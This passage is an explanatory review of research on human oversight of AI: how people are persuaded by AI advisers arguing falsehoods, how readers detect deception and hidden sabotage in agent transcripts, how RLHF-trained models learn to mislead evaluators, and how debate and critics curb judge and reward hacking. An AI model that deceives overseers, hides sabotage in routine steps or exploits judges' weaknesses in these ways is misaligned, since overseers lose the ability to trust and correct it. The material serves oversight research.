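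|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: GPT-4.5, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4.5, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: one-line message, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: one-line message, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
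| Experiment 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

A good record helped GPT-5 but made no significant difference for human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore compares GPT-5 with ordinary people discussing an unfamiliar subject, not with experts.

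Participants followed GPT-5 even though 94% of those who talked to it recognised it as an AI system without being told. People in Nahar and colleagues' study judged bad arguments more harshly when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but recognising an AI adviser evidently didn't make these participants wary of it. GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record, and trust fell from that high starting point when people saw evidence of errors.

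These experiments share the main weakness of laboratory studies of lie detection, because participants could check the advice only against their own knowledge. They earned nothing for being right, and the conversations in Experiment 1 lasted little more than a minute on average. The results are strong evidence about people who casually consult an AI system on something they don't know, but weaker evidence about a paid overseer with time and a search engine.

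### How much the truth helps

An overseer could do without an adviser's track record if false claims were harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from their experiments, where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. When the AI adviser disagreed with a participant, it won 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 71% if it was arguing for a falsehood. If we treat these figures as the rates at which people believed true and false claims, d′ is about 0.3, not much better than the 0.24 typical of lie detection.

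The truth's advantage grew with participants' confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%, mainly because people who were both sure and right became harder to mislead. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask AI systems about things they don't know, where the truth has the least advantage.

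Any benefit seems to require conversation. In Experiment 3, true one-line messages were no more persuasive than false ones, presumably because a single line gave participants no argument to check for flaws.

Human advisers found it harder to argue for false answers than for true ones. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, they won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing against it. They did worst, at 26%, when arguing for a false answer they had rejected at the start. GPT-5 won 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing against it, a gap that was not quite significant. The experiment was too small to establish that human and AI advisers differ in this way, but it gives no reason to expect AI systems to share people's difficulty in arguing for what they don't believe.

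GPT-5 was also more consistent than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On the questions that Experiment 4 also used, GPT-4.5 gave up its false position and admitted the right answer in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. A few probing questions from an overseer may therefore be less likely to make newer models abandon a false claim.

### Mistakes and intended deception

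After Experiment 1, the students had a fairly good idea of how often their adviser had been wrong, but they could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 if it had always been right in the first four conversations and 5.6 if it had always been wrong. For the always-wrong adviser, they rated "made errors or had incorrect information" at 5.7 and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" at 5.9. These two ratings were almost identical in the other groups too.

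GPT-4.5 was following an instruction to argue for false answers. Its four errors in a row were some evidence of intent, because an adviser guessing at random would get all four questions wrong only one time in 16. However, an honest adviser might also have got several of them wrong by sharing common misconceptions.

Honest mistakes and deception call for different responses. If a system has made an honest mistake, correcting its information may be enough, and its statements on other subjects may still be reliable. If it has been misleading people, the overseer needs to know who or what caused this, and should be suspicious of statements that nobody has checked. Jones and colleagues warn that people who mistake deception for error may respond with too little caution. However, an overseer deciding whether to act on a particular claim often needs to know only that the claim is wrong.

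The students' behaviour also didn't match their opinions. Those with the always-wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of seven, yet 61% of them had just followed it. People may still rely on a system even when they can describe its faults.

### Spotting deception in transcripts

People do much better when they read someone else's conversation with an AI system and judge whether the system behaved suspiciously. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked people to make this judgement about transcripts from earlier tests. In the Hidden Agenda set, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a suspicious link, run unexplained code or find someone's email address. In the Web of Lies set, an AI assistant defended wrong answers to factual questions. Individual readers correctly judged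 77.8% of the Hidden Agenda transcripts and 73.3% of the Web of Lies transcripts, far above the 54% accuracy of classic lie detection.

The higher score doesn't show that people detect deception better in AI systems than in other people. One reason is that 64% of the Hidden Agenda transcripts and 67% of the Web of Lies transcripts were deceptive. A reader who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about that much, so the readers' scores are less impressive than they would be if half the transcripts had been deceptive.

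The readers also had other advantages. They could see the whole exchange, including when a tutor meant to be discussing gardening brought up a strange link. They could search the web, which could expose the false claims in Web of Lies. They were asked to look for suspicious behaviour, so they had no reason to presume honesty as people do in conversation. They also came from a pool of workers with experience of evaluating AI systems.

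The selection of transcripts also affected the difficulty. Xu and colleagues counted a Hidden Agenda transcript as deceptive only if the original user had done what the AI wanted, and a Web of Lies transcript only if the user had abandoned a correct answer or become much less sure of it. The readers therefore caught many deceptions that had worked on the original user. But the researchers made the honest Hidden Agenda transcripts by having another model continue a conversation with no hidden aim. These transcripts contained no awkward request that needed explaining, which probably made them easy to recognise as honest.

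A third set, SHADE-Arena, was much harder. Its transcripts record AI agents carrying out office tasks, such as organising emails or managing accounts, while some of them secretly did something harmful. Individual readers were right only 43.8% of the time, although 67% of the transcripts were deceptive. A reader who could not tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones would get this score by calling about a third of them suspicious. People noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, but tended to miss sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrongly allocated amount. A bank transfer to the wrong account looks like any other unless the reader compares it with the instructions.

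Xu and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning from the transcripts because it would have made the deception too easy to spot. Human liars don't provide such a record, so an overseer who can read a system's reasoning is in a much better position than someone judging a stranger, provided the reasoning reflects what the system is really doing.

### Why AI help added little

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 81.7% of the transcripts correctly in each of the two conversational sets, so Xu and colleagues tried to combine its judgement with people's. The model and people made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing technical threats, such as a disguised link.

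The simplest way to use this difference is to accept the model's answer when it is confident and a person's otherwise. Across all the tasks, which also included science questions and long reading passages, this raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. It could hardly have worked on the deception sets, because the model was as confident when wrong as when right (an AUC of about 0.5), so its confidence couldn't indicate which transcripts needed a human reader.

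Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the items on which it was least confident. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. On items the model got right, people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it got wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and their improvement from 19.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. As with the lie flags in the previous section, people gained by adopting the machine's correct answers and seldom by correcting its errors.

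Only 17 of these items came from the deception sets, so the results for them are very uncertain. With the model's suggestions, people's accuracy on the 17 transcripts rose from 51% to 69%, still below the model's 82%.

The last method split each task into smaller questions. The model answered those it was sure about, people helped with the rest, and the model combined the answers. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it produced the wrong verdict on all 17 deception transcripts, because the smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation instead of what the reader was supposed to judge. The model turned the transcript in which a tutor promoted a malicious link into ten questions about gardening, covering weeds, groundcover plants and ways to deter cats. For an agent that had secretly moved money, it produced 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet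 columns and payment checks, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues propose instructing the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour at each stage, or showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. Both ideas seem sensible but still need testing. Deception often shows only in how a step relates to the whole task's purpose, so a reader who sees one small piece may find nothing wrong with it.

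### Explanations that raise confidence

AI systems usually explain their answers, and an overseer might use the explanations to judge whether the answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this. Participants read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old.

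People's estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. If the estimates followed the usual bell curves, this would correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4, only slightly better than for ordinary lie detection. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their own answers were more informative, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, equivalent to a d′ of about 1, but the default explanations did not convey this information to readers.

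Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second experiment, the AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with statements that gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, which was no real difference. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a mistake in an explanation, so they may have taken its length as a sign of competence.

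In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar gap on a different task. They asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations second.

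Explanations may not help even people who understand the subject. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students who had passed a mathematics test judged AI answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The study is too small to show that the working made their judgements worse. These students could solve many of the problems themselves, so they could check the answers independently, which most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not do.

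### Models trained on people's approval

Many AI systems have been trained in a way that resembles practising on thousands of judges, which the liars in a lie-detection experiment don't do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can reward the model for giving such answers.

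Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave early evidence that this happens. They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' answers were correct hardly more often than before.

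Evaluators became worse at catching errors after the models were trained. With one training method, they accepted 41% of wrong answers about the passages before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate on these questions rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, they learned to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to run. The training favoured answers that evaluators accepted. No one had asked the models to deceive, and nothing in the experiment required them to hold any belief about the evaluators.

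The evaluators' tight time limits probably made the problem worse, and models of that size are now far behind the best. Zhu and colleagues therefore re-examined the question with newer models. They needed far more judgements than students could provide, so they used three AI models as raters, after confirming that their ratings agreed moderately well with the students'.

Their measure, error verifiability, sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater would judge it correctly without seeing the working. The score is the rater's accuracy with the working, averaged over the four groups:

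error verifiability = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Because of the equal weights, a rater who accepts every answer gets 0.5 however many answers are correct, so a model can't score well just because it is usually right.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower error verifiability. The decline came mostly from their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot anyway. The measure reduces the effect of question difficulty by grouping answers by how the rater judged them without the working, but it may not remove it.

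Comparing the same model at different stages of training gives more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters failed to catch from the answer alone. When raters also saw the working from one open model, they caught 72% of these errors if the working was produced before the model was trained on preferences between answers, and 60% if it was produced afterwards. Zhu and colleagues think this training makes the working behind wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues. The result is consistent with the one from 2024, though the effect varied between models and tasks.

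### What makes errors easier to find

Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in numbered steps, in more formal language and in simpler words, but none of these changes reliably made errors easier to detect.

Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared an answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the working to point out where the attempts disagreed. This raised the score for all three models tested, by between 0.02 and 0.08. It did not reliably help with factual questions, where the other attempts may repeat the same error. For these questions, a stronger model checked each claim separately and marked those that were wrong or that it couldn't verify, which raised the score by between 0.03 and 0.09. These gains are modest, and the second method requires a fact-checker with more knowledge than the system it checks.

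The evidence is mixed on whether expressions of doubt help people judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high confidence. Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit from making only a model's less confident answers sound uncertain. Differences between the models may explain these results, because honest wording can help only if a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence did so in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, but not for GPT-5-mini on the deception transcripts. A system that intends to mislead also has no reason to express its doubts honestly.

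Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that human verifiers can follow, as in the work on "prover–verifier games" that Zhu and colleagues cite. This changes what the training rewards, whereas rewriting an explanation afterwards does not.

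## When AI advisers argue opposite sides

Someone who can't find the error in an AI system's answer could ask another AI system to look for it. The critic doesn't have to be honest, as long as it gains by proving the answer wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such an arrangement, called debate, in 2018.

### How debate and consultancy work

In a typical test of debate, experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign each answer to a different AI adviser to defend. The advisers write their opening arguments independently, then read and reply to each other's. The debate usually lasts three rounds in total, and in some versions the judge can question the advisers between rounds. The judge knows that one adviser is defending a false answer, but not which one, and chooses between the two answers at the end.

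Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate. The judge chooses between the same two answers but hears from only one adviser, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position.

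Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A lone adviser can leave out evidence against its answer, and a judge who has never heard of that evidence won't know to ask about it. An opponent who knows about it has a strong incentive to bring it up.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give an example about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The judge had to decide whether the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market, or funded research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable. The adviser defending the second, false answer argued that the research had failed and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Its opponent replied that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973, and that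 Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. In a consultancy, the judge would have heard about Concorde only if they had thought to ask whether any supersonic airliner had ever flown.

The honest adviser also made a mistake. According to the dates it gave, the ban came three years before Concorde entered service, so the ban can't have restricted an existing market. A more skilled opponent could have used this mistake to make the true answer look false. The judges also had instructions not to look anything up, so those who had never heard of Concorde had to rely on one adviser's word about it.

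### Quotations the judge can trust

The earliest experiments used arguments written by people and found no benefit from reading both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with 90 seconds to look at each story. Some also saw short extracts chosen to support each answer, and others saw the extracts plus an argument for each answer. The workers were most accurate when they saw the extracts without the arguments.

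The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Under the ordinary scoring rule, judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only extracts and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference.

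Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judge completely. The advisers could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, so the judge could trust the extracts without trusting the person who chose them. With human advisers, many of them from New York University's debating team, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI advisers. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in both studies.

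| | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human advisers | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI judges, GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate showed no benefit with GPT-4 in the earlier study, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it defended a wrong answer as a lone consultant, judges detected the deception 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants.

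Judges' mistakes support the idea that opponents expose selective evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies with human advisers, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the typical failure was that the honest adviser had not used the evidence well. This happened in 46% of wrong verdicts, so an opponent helps only if it finds what the other side has left out.

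Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment also stated how likely they thought each answer was, and earned a score for it:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, assigning 90% to the right answer scores about −0.15 and assigning it 10% scores −3.3, so confident mistakes are heavily penalised. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies, in which the judge consulted a single human adviser. Judges in these consultancies chose the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better on average by ignoring the adviser and saying 50%.

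Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making advisers more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This made AI judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Advisers got better at defending both answers, but in debate the one defending the true answer improved more. The debate result is encouraging, although genuine quotations from the story presumably made the true answer easier to defend.

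The benefit of letting the advisers reply to each other is less clear. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also tested "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads the cases for both answers but neither adviser sees the other's case. The judge was right about 77% of the time, close to its accuracy with debate. Most of the benefit of debate may therefore come from reading the evidence for both answers.

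The hidden story gave the advisers an obvious advantage in knowledge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI judges answer nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, science and logic that had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but where there was no hidden text, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They also warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

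### Debates about Covid-19

People overseeing AI systems often already have opinions, unlike judges asked about an unfamiliar story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore had 68 people judge scientific claims about Covid-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about Covid-19 and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite reference sources. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

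| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right about ten percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Among sceptical judges the advantage was only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But debate raised accuracy by about seven points for sceptical and other judges alike, so the results don't suggest that it works less well for sceptics. The two groups differed mainly in how they responded to a single adviser, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

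The next table divides the consultancies by whether the judge and the adviser were right at the start. It gives the percentage of judges who were right at the end, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right at first | 89.6% (135) | 49.3% (140) |
| Judge wrong at first | 74.7% (83) | 18.9% (90) |

When a wrong adviser opposed judges who had started with the right answer, their accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Their accuracy could not have risen, but a drop of about half is still a bad result. Judges in debates also heard a case for the false answer, but only about 13% of the mainstream judges who started out right ended up wrong.

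Taking both rows together, judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a right adviser and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. This makes it possible to estimate how consultancy would compare if advisers were right more often than half the time:

percentage correct = (share of right advisers × 84%) + (share of wrong advisers × 37%)

If judges behaved the same way, consultancy would match the 70% accuracy of debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79% but still reject only 37% of its wrong answers. Debate is therefore most useful for catching the errors of an adviser that is usually right, and overall accuracy may not show this benefit.

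Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. They were overconfident in both cases, especially when more than 80% sure.

### Judges who start with a false belief

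Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and exascale computers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers, and each participant judged one session. About half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This made them likely to choose the wrong answer to the more specific question the advisers argued about.

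The 92 people who judged a debate alone went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. The 80 who had a consultancy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but people who start below 50% can improve just by guessing. If all 92 had tossed a coin, their expected accuracy would have been 50%, a rise of 8.7 points, which is more than half of the actual 16.3. Accuracy among judges with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

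The final figure, 53 correct verdicts out of 92, is not clearly above chance either, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be luck in groups of this size.

The judges' changes of mind are better evidence for debate. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four went the other way. If those 23 had been guessing again, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, because more judges started out wrong. Guessing would produce a split at least as favourable as 19 to 4 less than 2% of the time.

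Two more groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. With this many people, the plausible range for the final figure is 53% to 64%, so debate seems to leave judges slightly better than chance.

People's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after they consulted a single AI adviser, but their accuracy did not improve. After a debate between advisers arguing opposite sides, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%.

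### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three after the experiment, so the members of each group never met. In weighted voting, the verdicts of more confident judges counted for more.

| | Number | Before | After | Plausible range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 38–60% |
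| Debate, single judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 47–67% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 51–73% |
| Debate, weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 54–75% |

Guessing explains much less of the improvement here, only 4.2 of the 19.4 points that weighted voting gained. Both kinds of voting ended above chance, and their final figures are plausible, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time should produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. The case for weighting votes by confidence is weaker. Weighted voting got only two more groups right than a simple majority did, and dividing the same 216 people differently could easily change that.

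Discussion in small groups did not add to the accuracy people had gained from the debate, perhaps because they had all just read the same arguments. Among the 127 participants who took part in these discussions, accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

Panels of AI judges sometimes did worse after conferring. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to switch answers as one in the majority, whichever side was right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

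### When an opponent has something to add

Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges too. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so the advisers could teach them less than they could teach people.

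In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict when debate would help. They tested five pairings of a stronger AI model with a weaker judge. The stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a second copy of it acted as critic. The critic could agree with the solution, and the judge could see the whole problem.

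Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, and debate made no difference. The stronger model was better at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough.

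For debate to help, the judge also had to check what the critic said. In the pairings where it helped, judges nearly always worked through the solution themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead. It is impossible to tell from these five pairings which condition matters more, because both held in the same three and failed in the other two.

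A single criticism produced the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts. This agrees with the result from double consultancy and suggests that an overseer could save effort by asking a well-informed critic for its strongest objection and then checking it.

### Advisers that learn to exploit the judge

Developers hope to use debate to train AI systems as well as to check their answers. But an adviser rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. Models trained on people's approval may develop a similar problem.

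Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the solutions became less accurate. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. If a share *r* of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the rewards were

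solver's reward = *r*

critic's reward = 1 − *r*

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, and it stayed near its peak as training went on. That stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

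This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

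Human judges also have weaknesses that a trained adviser could discover. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of wrong verdicts, and the dishonest adviser played on the judge's mistaken intuitions in 29%. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that dishonest advisers could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that juries of people with different weaknesses might reduce the danger.

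Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their advisers to win over the judges. They found gains with models that were only told to argue for one side. An adviser that had practised on human judges for thousands of rounds could be much harder to resist.
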